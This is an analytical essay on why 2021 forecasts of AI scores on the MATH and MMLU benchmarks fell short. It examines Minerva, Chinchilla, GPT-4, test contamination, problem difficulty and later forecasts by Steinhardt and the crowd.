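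Steinhardt argued from his own surprise that the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the crowd. He had expected less progress than the forecasters did, but he believed he expected more than most of his colleagues, and some of his students thought he expected much more. He added that when his group released the MATH dataset, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

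The argument is plausible, but its second step rests on impressions, and no survey of researchers' MATH forecasts from 2021 exists to test it. Steinhardt became less sure of it a year later, after AI experts who made formal forecasts did better than generalists. In *AI forecasting two years in* he explained that the experts he had in mind earlier had only given opinions in hallway conversations. Those who later wrote down probabilities may have been better informed, and they probably thought harder. His own reaction and Wei's number still show that people who knew the field could underestimate progress on MATH in 2021, but they are much weaker evidence about the typical researcher.

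### How far the doubts go on each test

The low median forecast for MATH reflected what forecasters believed. Lifland, Samotsvety and the researchers closest to the dataset all expected lower scores than the crowd did, and a wider curve or a larger prize probably wouldn't have moved the median from 12.7% to anywhere near 50%. But the interface did make the crowd look more surprised than it probably was. Many entrants may have thought there was a small chance of a jump in scores that their forecasts didn't record, so the crowd's curve isn't good evidence that they put the odds at one in a million. It is fairer to say that the result fell somewhere beyond the 95th percentile, as Lifland judged it did for his own forecast.

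The median MMLU forecast for June 2022 was too low, and Lifland's lower forecast suggests that the interface did not cause this. But a modestly wider 90% interval could have included the result, so the miss is only weak evidence of overconfidence. There is no check for MMLU similar to Samotsvety's forecast, which covered only MATH.

The cap explains the miss much less well for the MMLU forecast for June 2023, where the median was 63.4% and the result was 86.4%. A bell curve centered on that median would have needed a standard deviation of about 14 points to include the result in its 90% interval, and would then have put 15% of its probability below the 48.9% that UnifiedQA had already scored. Forecasters could have held skewed beliefs that the site did not let them enter, but their median would still have been far too low.

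## Tracing what produced the scores

The forecasters believed their low medians, which leaves the question of what they failed to anticipate. Four systems set the records that beat those medians: Minerva on MATH and Chinchilla on MMLU in 2022, then GPT-4 on MMLU and a mathematically trained version of GPT-4 on MATH in 2023. The misses are harder to excuse if these systems combined existing methods and data, which forecasters could have allowed for, than if they relied on a discovery that forecasters had little chance of foreseeing.

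### Minerva on MATH

Minerva was built on PaLM, which came in three sizes, with about 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Before further training, even the largest PaLM model did little better on MATH than GPT-2 had.

Lewkowycz and colleagues trained all three models further on technical text. Their collection held 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about half from scientific preprints and half from web pages containing mathematical notation. Programs that gather web text for language models often remove formulas, so the Minerva team wrote filters that kept them.

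In the test, the model was shown four problems with worked solutions before each question. It then wrote out its own working before giving an answer, a technique called chain-of-thought. The largest model attempted each problem 64 times, and its most common answer was chosen by majority voting.

Voting helps because mistakes tend to differ from one another. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts, and the other 70% are split evenly among ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets 7% of the votes, so the right answer wins easily, and the model gets full credit for a problem it usually gets wrong.

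| Parameters | PaLM | After mathematical training | With voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, training on mathematical text added 24.8 points and voting added 16.7. Increasing the model's size from 62 to 540 billion parameters added 6.9 points with voting and 6.0 without it. The smallest Minerva model, with one attempt per problem, beat a PaLM model more than 60 times its size.

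These gains cannot be credited to each ingredient separately, because each made the others more useful. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised PaLM's score by 7 points, but raised Minerva's score with voting by 25. The table probably understates the effect of size, since the largest Minerva model trained on only 26 billion tokens of the technical text, compared with 109 billion for the middle one and 164 billion for the smallest (which saw the same material several times).

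The contribution of chain-of-thought is harder to isolate because Lewkowycz and colleagues give no MATH score for Minerva without written working. On MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, writing out the working and voting over 16 attempts together raised the largest model's score from 63.9% to 75.0%. Voting on MATH also depends on the working, since the attempts come from different lines of reasoning.

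### Chinchilla on MMLU

Chinchilla's record came from dividing the same computing budget differently between model size and training text. Training a language model takes roughly *C* = 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. With *C* fixed, a larger model has to be trained on less text.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make models larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Many laboratories followed this approach, and GPT-3 and Gopher were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

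Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of their methods was to fit the formula

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *L* is the model's error in predicting the next token. *E* is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is not fully predictable. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the amount of text grows. If a model is very large but has read little, most of the avoidable error is in the third term, and adding parameters does almost nothing about it. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow in about equal proportion, so that ten times the budget buys roughly 3.2 times as much of each. They traced the older advice partly to Kaplan's use of one training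 schedule for every model, which distorted the results of the shorter runs.

The usual rule of thumb drawn from this work is 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two and Gopher about one. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the rule only minimizes training error for a fixed training budget, and developers now exceed it to get small models that are cheap to run. In 2022, though, the large models were all trained on fewer tokens than the rule recommends.

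Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same amount of computation. It scored 7.5 points higher than Gopher on MMLU on average, doing better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), the way the model splits text into tokens, and the mix of sources, so training a smaller model on more text may not explain the whole gain.

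Gopher, which followed the older scaling advice, accounts for only 2.9 points of the crowd's 10.4-point miss on the June 2022 MMLU forecast, and Chinchilla accounts for the other 7.5. Without Chinchilla, the forecast might have looked fairly accurate.

Gopher's own lead over GPT-3 is harder to explain. By the compute formula, Gopher used only about 1.6 times as much computing power, which is unlikely to account for most of its 16-point lead. Better training text is a more plausible cause, although the two scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

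### GPT-4 and the records of 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's MMLU score as 86.4% but omits the model's size, its training compute and the makeup of its training text. Without these details, readers can't break down the sources of the score as they can for Minerva, though they can still use the report to eliminate some explanations.

OpenAI gave GPT-4 five solved examples before each MMLU question, and the model then chose a letter. OpenAI mentions using chain-of-thought only on a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems. The MMLU score also came from the base model, before OpenAI used human ratings to train it to be a better assistant. On average, this later training made no difference to scores on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI used to compare the two versions. The gain must therefore have come mostly from the initial training, through an unknown mix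 of a larger model, more or better text, and more efficient methods.

It was a large gain for one model. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 70.0%, and the best score by another laboratory's model under similar conditions was 70.7%.

OpenAI may have been less surprised than outsiders. Its researchers used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to accurately predict GPT-4's final error on a body of computer code. They also predicted its success rate on most of the problems in a programming benchmark. They do not claim to have predicted the MMLU score, and they note that some abilities remain hard to forecast. But they could measure how their own methods scaled, while the Hypermind entrants had to guess from published scores.

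The MATH record of 69.6% is easier to trace. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, started from the base GPT-4 and trained it further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, far less than Minerva's 38.5 billion but more strictly selected. They then had the model attempt practice problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained it briefly on those, only to teach it to write one step per line. Finally, they generated up to 1,860 solutions per test problem and took a majority vote.

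"Let's Verify Step by Step" used voting only as a baseline. Its main focus was a second model, which learned from 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and picked the solution it rated highest. This method scored 78.2% on MATH, but Steinhardt excluded the result because the training data included 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems.

Steinhardt later tried to estimate how much each factor contributed to the gain from Minerva's record to this one. His figures are guesses, since neither team ran the experiments needed to check them.

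| Suggested cause | Steinhardt's guess, in points |
|---|---|
| Training on the model's own correct solutions | +8 |
| GPT-4 being larger than Minerva | +5 |
| A better balance between size and text, as in Chinchilla | +4 |
| More training text overall | +2 |
| Less text in the extra mathematical training | −1 |

The guesses add up to 18 points, while the actual gain was 19.3. Voting over more attempts might account for the difference. Minerva's voting had reached 97% of its eventual accuracy by 64 attempts, so many more attempts would have added about 1.5 points. But Lightman and colleagues tested only 500 problems, which gives the 69.6% a standard error of about 2 points, so the 1.3-point difference could also be chance.

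The largest item in the table is among the least certain. Steinhardt based it on earlier work in which a similar method raised a score on grade-school problems from 74% to 82%. The items for size and balance depend on facts about GPT-4 that OpenAI has not published. Still, his list makes it plausible that several ordinary improvements together produced the 2023 record, rather than a single breakthrough.

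### What nobody had tried by August 2021

The 6.9% score on MATH was a poor guide to what existing technology could do, because researchers had hardly tested the larger models. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the largest GPT-3 in only one way. They showed it eight problems with only the final answers, because worked solutions would not fit in the prompt, and limited its answer to 20 tokens. OpenAI did not let outsiders fine-tune that model, and its service could not handle the millions of extra exercises that had helped GPT-2.

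| Model | Mathematical training | Writes out its working? | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Extra exercises and MATH practice problems | No | 6.9% |
| The same model | The same | Yes | 5.3% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | MATH practice problems | No | 5.6% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | None | No | 5.2% |
| Minerva, 8 billion (2022) | Technical text | Yes | 14.1% |
| The same model with voting (2022) | The same | Yes | 25.4% |

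Before August 2021, nobody had published a MATH result for a very large model with substantial mathematical training, or for any large model that wrote out its working.

The smallest Minerva gives some idea of what they were missing. It had a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, and by the formula for training compute, its mathematical training took only about 3% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. With voting, it scored twice the crowd's forecast for June 2022. Its underlying model was the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, which Lewkowycz and colleagues also fine-tuned on MATH's practice problems, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had done with GPT-3. That version scored 5.6%, the same as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. PaLM did better only after much more training on mathematics.

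OpenAI could perhaps have scored higher with the full GPT-3. Minerva's voting scores were 43.4% at 62 billion parameters and 50.3% at 540 billion, and interpolating between them gives about 47% for a model of GPT-3's size. GPT-3 would probably have scored lower than that, because it was trained on less than half as much text as PaLM. Even 30% or 35% would have been far above the crowd's forecast.

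All this was harder to see in August 2021. Most of the technical text was available, but researchers did not publish chain-of-thought prompting until January 2022, or majority voting for language models until that March. The few existing experiments were misleading. GPT-2 scored lower when it wrote out its working. Adding about 3 gigabytes of real mathematical discussion from the website Math StackExchange to the exercises did not help either, as a small GPT-2 scored 6.0% with it and 6.2% without. A forecaster who read these results carefully had some reason to doubt that written working or mathematical text would help, though both later made Minerva work.

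Hendrycks and colleagues also gave careful readers a hint that scores might rise further, suggesting that written working could help once models became more reliable. They had tried it on a model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. A forecaster could reasonably have given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that a larger model would already benefit and that somebody would find this out before the following June. That chance would have justified a much longer upper tail, though not a median forecast of 50%.

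### The extrapolation to 10<sup>35</sup> parameters

The forecasters could also cite Hendrycks and colleagues' calculation that models would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40% on MATH. Minerva passed 40% with 62 billion. But the calculation held up surprisingly well as an estimate of what size alone could do.

The largest PaLM had 360 times as many parameters as the record-setting GPT-2, or about 2.6 tenfold increases. At 1.3 points per tenfold increase, the trend predicts a score of 6.9 + 2.6 × 1.3, or about 10%. PaLM scored 8.8%. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 had been trained specifically on mathematical exercises and PaLM had not, but PaLM's result gives no reason to think the original estimate understated the effect of size.

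The assumption that the slope would stay the same under other kinds of training was wrong. Among the Minerva models with voting, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 14 points, eleven times the gain among the GPT-2 models. Mathematical training raised the scores at every size and also increased the gain from adding parameters.

The estimate also depended heavily on the scale used for the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues extended a straight line in percentage points. If they had extended it in log-odds, the same two GPT-2 scores would have implied a need for about 10<sup>19</sup> parameters, which is still impractical but smaller by a factor of 10<sup>16</sup>. An estimate this sensitive to a reasonable change of method cannot support a confident forecast.

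Hendrycks and colleagues' conclusion that MATH would need new algorithms is harder to score. Minerva kept PaLM's architecture and next-token prediction task, but it differed in its training data and in the researchers' use of chain-of-thought and voting at test time. If those two techniques count as new algorithms, the conclusion was right. But the paper gave no date, so a forecaster who expected slow progress because of it had to assume that such methods would take years to arrive. Both techniques appeared within eight months of the contest's opening, and neither was complicated.

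### How often new benchmarks jump

A forecaster who didn't know which method would work could still have checked how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks. One precedent is LAMBADA, a 2016 test in which a system must supply the last word of a passage. *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2016) raised the record from 7.3% to 49% in the year the test appeared, by applying models that others had designed for a different task. Scores on MATH started and ended at almost the same points.

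SuperGLUE scores also rose quickly. Its creators' best model scored 71.5 in the spring of 2019, and by October Google's T5 model had reached 88.9, just below the human score of 89.8. MMLU scores rose more slowly, by only 5 points between the largest GPT-3's few-shot result in 2020 and the opening of the contest.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues had plotted several such histories in *Dynabench* (2021), published a few months before the contest. Their chart rescales each benchmark so that readers can compare progress from the first score to human performance. A year later, Steinhardt's group noticed in the chart that scores often made huge gains at once and then rose more slowly. Progress on LAMBADA eventually slowed as well. Hoffmann and colleagues list four large models from 2020 to 2022 that were tested on it without any solved examples, and all scored between 74.5% and 77.4%.

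If that pattern is typical, MATH had more room for a surprise than MMLU in August 2021, because MATH was only five months old and had not yet had its first big jump. But the pattern partly reflects which benchmarks people choose to plot, since tests on which nobody makes progress attract little attention and seldom appear in charts of rapid gains.

The next table uses log-odds to apply the three precedents to the contest's starting scores of 6.9% and 48.9%. It treats the SuperGLUE score as a percentage of correct answers, although the score is an average of several measures.

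| Precedent | Gain in log-odds | Same gain on MATH | Same gain on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 2020 to August 2021 | 0.20 | 8% | 54% |
| SuperGLUE, spring to October 2019 | 1.16 | 19% | 75% |
| LAMBADA, within 2016 | 2.50 | 47% | 92% |

Three hand-picked cases cannot give precise probabilities, but they suggest a range of about 8% to 47% for MATH in June 2022, with a middle value not far above the crowd's 12.7%. Minerva's 50.3% is just outside that range, so a forecaster using these precedents would still have been moderately surprised. For MMLU, the range is 54% to 92%, and the actual score of 67.5% is well within it.

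Later work also suggests keeping a forecast's median low and its upper tail long. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) models how records improve in video-game speedrunning and on AI benchmarks. It concludes that sudden large improvements in machine learning are unlikely but that forecasters cannot rule them out.

The pace of releases also mattered, because a score can't rise until somebody publishes a better model. By Steinhardt's later count, three language models had set broad new records between the start of 2019 and August 2021, a little over one a year. If such models arrived at random at that rate, there was about a 39% chance that none would appear in the ten months before the first deadline, and about a 7% chance that three or more would. Three appeared: Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. The 2022 scores therefore reflected an unusually busy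 year of releases as well as better methods.

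## Testing what the scores measured

A benchmark score depends on how capable the model is and how hard the questions are, and the 2021 forecasters could have been wrong about either. If MATH was easier than its reputation suggested, the jump to 50.3% was mostly evidence about the test, and a forecaster could keep nearly the same view of language models.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote one of the Metaculus questions on MATH and had bet money on slow AI progress, concluded soon after Google announced Minerva that MATH had turned out surprisingly easy, rather than that language models had turned out surprisingly good at mathematics. He had relied on what its creators and others wrote about MATH, and had seen only the problems they chose to show. When he downloaded the dataset, he found that much of it was "plug-and-chug", meaning that the solver only has to put numbers into a standard method. Wolfram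 Alpha, a website that solves equations, could do some of the problems. He also thought the starting score was low because nobody had fine-tuned a model larger than GPT-2, but a fine-tuned GPT-3 had done no better.

One of the people betting against Barnett agreed that the result mostly showed what existing models could already do, but thought this was a reason to expect faster progress. Barnett answered that anyone who already believed large models could do routine problems had little reason to change their views.

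That answer is coherent, but a forecaster who had called the test hard still has a mistake to correct. Barnett had treated a high MATH score as a sign of advanced AI without knowing what such a score required. People who judge other milestones by their descriptions may be overrating those too, and Barnett concluded in a later retrospective that he had overrated most of the milestones in his bet this way.

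A simple model can divide the forecast error between the system's ability and the test's difficulty. Suppose the log-odds of a right answer equal ability minus difficulty, and the forecaster's uncertainty about each follows an independent normal distribution. Minerva beat the forecast by 1.94 in log-odds. Bayes' rule splits that amount in proportion to the two variances. A forecaster who was equally unsure of both should raise her estimate of ability by 0.97 and lower her estimate of difficulty by 0.97. If her standard deviation for difficulty was twice that for ability, she should raise her estimate of ability by only a fifth of the error, or 0.39. She should leave it unchanged only if she was already certain of the models' ability, but in 2021 researchers had hardly tested large models on mathematics.

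Steinhardt's group had less room to blame the test, since they had compiled the problems themselves.

### How hard the problems were

MATH's difficulty levels suggest an easier test than Hendrycks and colleagues described. They wrote that straightforward school methods would not solve most of the problems, and that even the easiest were harder than earlier plug-and-chug benchmarks. Within each subject, the problems people find easiest are level 1 and the hardest are level 5. The first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for middle-school pupils, are often level 1, while AIME questions are level 5. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* counts 1,324 level-5 problems among the 5,000 in the test set, or 26%, so nearly three-quarters of the test is below the level of the competition problems MATH is known for.

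Some problems in the MATH benchmark are very easy. The sample problem in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) asks for the number of ways to choose *n* things from *n*, which is 1. Even level 4 includes textbook exercises. One that Lewkowycz and colleagues reproduce asks where a line parallel to *y* = 4*x* + 6 crosses the *y*-axis if it passes through (5, 10). The slope is 4, so the line is 20 lower at *x* = 0 than at *x* = 5, and it crosses at −10.

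Barnett later estimated that about 80% of the problems were routine. The small human trial suggests this is too high, at least for an adult some years out of school. If the student who disliked mathematics had an 80% chance of solving each problem, the chance of solving only 8 out of 20 would be about 1 in 10,000. But the student had just three minutes per problem and may have forgotten methods that a well-prepared pupil would find routine.

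Easy problems were also hard for 2021 models. The record-holding GPT-2 solved only about 15% of level-1 problems and 4% of level-5 problems. Its results by subject hardly matched what people find difficult, since it did best in precalculus (8.8%) and worst in number theory (4.8%). Going from failing most of the easiest problems to solving half of the whole test is a large improvement, even if much of the test would be routine for a good student.

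It is less clear how far the records of 2022 and 2023 depended on solving difficult problems. If Barnett's 80% figure is right, a system could have reached both 50.3% and 69.6% by solving only routine problems. By the official difficulty levels, a system that failed every level-5 problem could still have scored 73.5%.

Minerva probably got most of its right answers on the easier levels. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the middle-sized model's solutions to 100 problems, 20 from each level, to see how often a right answer rested on bad reasoning. At level 5, 30% of the right answers did, but the average across levels was 8% when each level was weighted by how many right answers it supplied. With equal weights, the average would have been at least 11%, so the easier levels must have supplied more than their share of right answers. These flawed solutions explain little of the overall score, since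 removing 8% of the model's right answers lowers its single-attempt score from 27.6% to about 25%.

By January 2025, when Barnett's question resolved at 94.8%, easy problems alone could no longer explain the record score. Even if 80% of the test was routine, a system with that score had to solve at least 74% of the remaining problems. It also had to solve at least 80% of the level 5 problems.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on real contest papers support Barnett's view of the earlier scores. Each AMC 10 and AMC 12 question has five options, so guessing scores 20% on average. On recent papers, two versions of GPT-4 scored 24% and 28% on the AMC 10 and 20% and 32% on the AMC 12. GPT-4 scored 69.6% on MATH a few months later, but that version had extra training and many attempts per problem. The AMC scores are also imprecise, with a standard error of about 9 points each, because a paper has only 25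 questions. Still, the gap between the MATH and AMC scores is wide enough to suggest either that MATH is considerably easier than the contests named in its description, or that the models had already seen some of it.

### Whether the models had seen the problems

Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training text. The model may then recall an answer that it could not work out. Both benchmarks were at risk because their creators had collected the questions from the internet.

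Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for this in three ways, using the middle-sized Minerva:

- They took 100 problems on which the model's attempts agreed most strongly on the right answer, searched the mathematical web pages in its training text for similar passages, and read the 250 closest. None contained the problems.
- They changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved. Its accuracy showed no clear preference for the originals.
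- They compared 256 of its solutions to each test problem with the official solution. For only 160 of the 5,000 problems did any correct attempt closely match the official text.

The last check limits how much copied solutions could have raised the score. If the model had memorised all 160, removing them would lower its voting score from 43.4% to about 40%. But a model can also remember an answer without the official working, and the first search did not cover all the text Google used to train PaLM.

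A new exam is a cleaner test of whether a model is relying on memorized answers. The Minerva team collected its web pages in January 2022, then tested the models on Poland's national mathematics exam from May of that year. The middle-sized model scored 57%, equal to the national average in 2021, and the largest scored 65%. These scores are hard to explain by memorization. They also fit the idea that Minerva had learned ordinary school mathematics well, which is roughly what Barnett thought MATH required.

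GPT-4's scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI included some of MATH's practice problems in the model's training, along with problems from GSM8k, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic. The contest's rules allowed this, but it means that GPT-4 had practiced for the test. To check its exam results for contamination, OpenAI searched the training text for three random 50-character strings from each question, removed any question with a match, and rescored the rest. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, 39% of the questions had matches, and removing them raised the text-only model's score from 161 to 167. Leaked questions had evidently not inflated that result, although this kind of search misses reworded questions.

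Lightman and colleagues also tried their system on 224 questions from science and mathematics exams, including the AMC 10 and 12, that were released after its training text was collected. Their method for choosing among solutions kept its advantage. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. With written working and voting among multiple answers, GPT-4 scored 0.338 on the new 2023 exam and 0.396 on earlier ones, some of which were easier. Familiarity with the earlier exams therefore raised its score by at most about a sixth.

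For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students write two new versions of each of 279 level-5 problems from MATH. The simple version changed details, usually numbers, so that the original method still worked. The hard version changed the problem just enough that the original method no longer worked. Both versions had new answers, so a model could not succeed by remembering the old one.

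| Model | Original | Simple rewrite | Hard rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B, a small model specialised in mathematics | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

MetaMath's results are typical of memorisation. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's practice set but only 5% of those from the test set, and it lost most of its score when a few numbers were changed. GPT-4 Turbo solved more than half of the originals, all of which came from the hardest level, and lost less than 2 points (five problems out of 279) on the simple rewrites. Neither memorised answers nor easy problems can explain GPT-4 Turbo's results.

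The drop on the hard rewrites is more difficult to interpret, because those problems really are harder. The models had learned methods that worked on new numbers, and part of the drop came from using those methods where they no longer applied. One original problem asks for the chance that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten to give presentations were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The hard version also requires the second presenter to have sat between the first and the third, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes solved the old problem instead and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues read 20 mistakes from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to this kind of memorization.

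An earlier study by Srivastava and colleagues (2024) found a much larger drop in accuracy after turning MATH problems into templates with changeable numbers. Huang and colleagues report that drop as 58% to 80% relative to the originals. The best model in the earlier study was GPT-4, so its result is more relevant to the 2023 record than the later models' scores are. Huang and colleagues saw no such gap and took this as a sign that newer models were more robust. The two studies used different models and different rewrites, so there is some doubt about how much of the original GPT-4's success on MATH would have carried over to altered problems.

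To test simpler mathematics, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems carefully matched to the style of GSM8k. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Some models, including several in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, while the leading models did about equally well on both. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern after changing the numbers in GSM8k problems, with a gap of about 1 point for GPT-4o and 6 for a small Gemma model.

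There is less evidence on MMLU. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) shows one test question that appears almost word for word, with its answer, in the training data of Meta's Llama models, and another that appears without its answer. Such leaks could have raised Chinchilla's and GPT-4's scores too, but two examples from another company's training data cannot show by how much.

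### Faulty answer keys, grading and multiple choice

MMLU itself also contains errors. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), researchers checked a subset of the questions by hand, against the original source where they could, and found errors in too large a share to ignore.

Errors in the answer key usually make a strong model look worse. As an illustration, if 5% of the key were wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score 95%. GPT-4's 86.4% would correspond to about 91% on a corrected key, assuming its wrong answers were spread evenly across the other three options. Only a model that had memorised the faulty key would gain from the errors, so they are a poor explanation for scores above the forecasts.

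Minerva's record on MATH did not come from more generous grading either. Lewkowycz and colleagues graded answers with software that recognises equivalent formulas, such as 1/√3 and √3/3, where simple text matching would mark one wrong, but this added only about 1 point.

The 2021 forecasters knew that MMLU was multiple choice, which clearly helps a model, and they had past scores in that format to guide them. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, the June 2022 forecast of 57.1% corresponds to knowing 43% of the answers, and the result of 67.5% corresponds to knowing 57%. Correcting for guessing therefore widens the 2022 miss from 10.4 points to about 14, and the 2023 miss from 23 points to about 31.

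The options can also help in subtler ways, since recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, and a solver can sometimes rule out three wrong answers without knowing the right one. This limits what a high score proves about professional skill, because doctors, for example, have to diagnose patients without a list of four possible answers. But the models of 2020 got the same help, so the options do not explain why scores rose faster than forecasters expected.

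### Harder tests since MATH

Models kept progressing on harder mathematics, where they should have stalled if MATH had been an unusually easy test with an inflated reputation. The model o1-mini scored 78.5% on the hard rewrites of level-5 problems, higher than GPT-4o's score on the originals. By July 2025, according to OpenAI, one of its experimental models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is much harder than the AMC or the AIME.

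Epoch AI also built a harder benchmark, FrontierMath, by asking mathematicians to write new problems that are far more difficult than those in MATH and have answers a computer can verify. Forecasters on Metaculus predicted that the best score by the end of 2025 would be 43.4%. That figure is weaker evidence than the Olympiad because it is only a forecast.

What Barnett wrote about Minerva is compatible with these later results, since a model can reach 50% on MATH mostly by solving routine problems, even if later models can solve olympiad ones. But the later results weaken the inference that the surprise on MATH was peculiar to one dataset and could therefore be set aside. In 2022, it was reasonable to expect that models would take much longer to solve the difficult problems in MATH than the rest, but they did not, and they went on to solve problems harder than any in the dataset.

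A broader version of the objection remains, which is that people may overestimate how hard any problem is for a machine when the answer is short and easy to check. Laboratories can train models on huge numbers of such problems because a program can check which attempts succeeded. MATH and FrontierMath both consist of problems like this, but much mathematical work does not. A proof has to be right at every step, and there may be no answer key. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses open-ended problems from recent olympiads to test whether AI systems can find the mistakes in other models' solutions. Its graders count a step as wrong if it contains an error or depends on an earlier error. Under that rule, many of the level-5 answers that earned Minerva full marks on MATH would have failed. OpenAI's Olympiad result, which required written proofs, is better evidence about this kind of work than any score on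 MATH.

A model that can solve a problem may not do so reliably. The middle-sized Minerva found the right final answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of MATH problems, and Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the figure would still be more than 68% after removing answers it had reached by luck. On a single attempt, it scored 27.6%. The higher figures are of little benefit to a user who cannot tell which attempt is correct. A high average is also less reassuring for long tasks than for tests. A system that gets each step right 94.8% of the time, with nobody checking, would complete 20 independent steps without error only about 34% of the time.

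## Forecasts made after the first miss

By July 2022, anyone forecasting MATH or MMLU knew how badly the first forecasts had missed. On 17 July, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and the crowds on Metaculus and Hypermind were predicting the same scores under the same rules.

| Median forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021 | 21% | 63.4% |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
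| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | about 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

All three new MATH forecasts came within 6 points of the result. On MMLU, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were about 4 points too low, and the Hypermind crowd was 14 points too low.

Much of the improvement took no skill, since repeating Minerva's 50.3% as the forecast would have cut the error on MATH from 48.6 points to 19.3. A better test of whether forecasters learned from the first miss is how much they expected scores to rise from the new starting points.

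### The Hypermind crowd's second attempt

| Gain from June 2022 to June 2023, in log-odds | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Actual gain | 0.82 | 1.12 |

The Hypermind crowd seems to have started from the new scores and kept almost exactly the pace it had expected a year earlier. That was defensible for MATH, since scores on a new benchmark often jump once and then climb more slowly. It is harder to defend for MMLU, because the record had just risen 18.6 points in ten months and the crowd expected a rise of 5 points in the next twelve.

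Hypermind's entrants also had more time than the others. Their forecasts closed on 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt wrote publicly that 72.5% looked too low for MMLU, because combining the skills of Chinchilla and Minerva would already give 74.2%. The MMLU result still fell far outside the crowd's final distribution. Steinhardt judged the crowd's MATH forecast better than his own because it was narrower and still included the result.

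One participant wondered whether forecasts that people hadn't updated since 2021 were lowering the crowd's forecast. This is unlikely, because stale forecasts of around 21% would have made the MATH curve very wide, and it was narrow.

### How Steinhardt made his forecasts

Steinhardt published the steps of his forecasting method before he knew the results. He and his research group spent one hour listing considerations, looking up facts, writing down first forecasts, discussing them and revising them.

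For MATH, they began by listing ways to improve on Minerva. The right-hand column below gives Steinhardt's guesses, made a year later, at what each had contributed to the new record.

| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022, in points | Steinhardt's later guess |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose among attempts | 8, at most 25 | 0 (the contest rules excluded it) |
| More mathematical training | about 5 | −1 |
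| Better chain-of-thought | 3 to 5, at most 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and text | 4 | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More training text overall | not listed | 2 |

Each estimate was based on some reasoning. The 25 points in the first row are the gain the middle-sized Minerva would have made over voting if it could always have picked a correctly reasoned answer from its own attempts. For the balance between model size and training text, the group judged a model trained like Chinchilla to be about as good as a PaLM-style model four times larger. Making Minerva 8.7 times larger had added 7 points. A fourfold increase is about two-thirds of that on a logarithmic scale, so 4 points was a fair estimate.

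Steinhardt did not add up the rows, because he doubted that all the improvements would happen. If a large organisation tried to raise the score, he expected a gain of 21 points, which put the median at 71%. He gave a 25% chance to a gain of less than 14 points and a 20% chance to a gain of more than 28.

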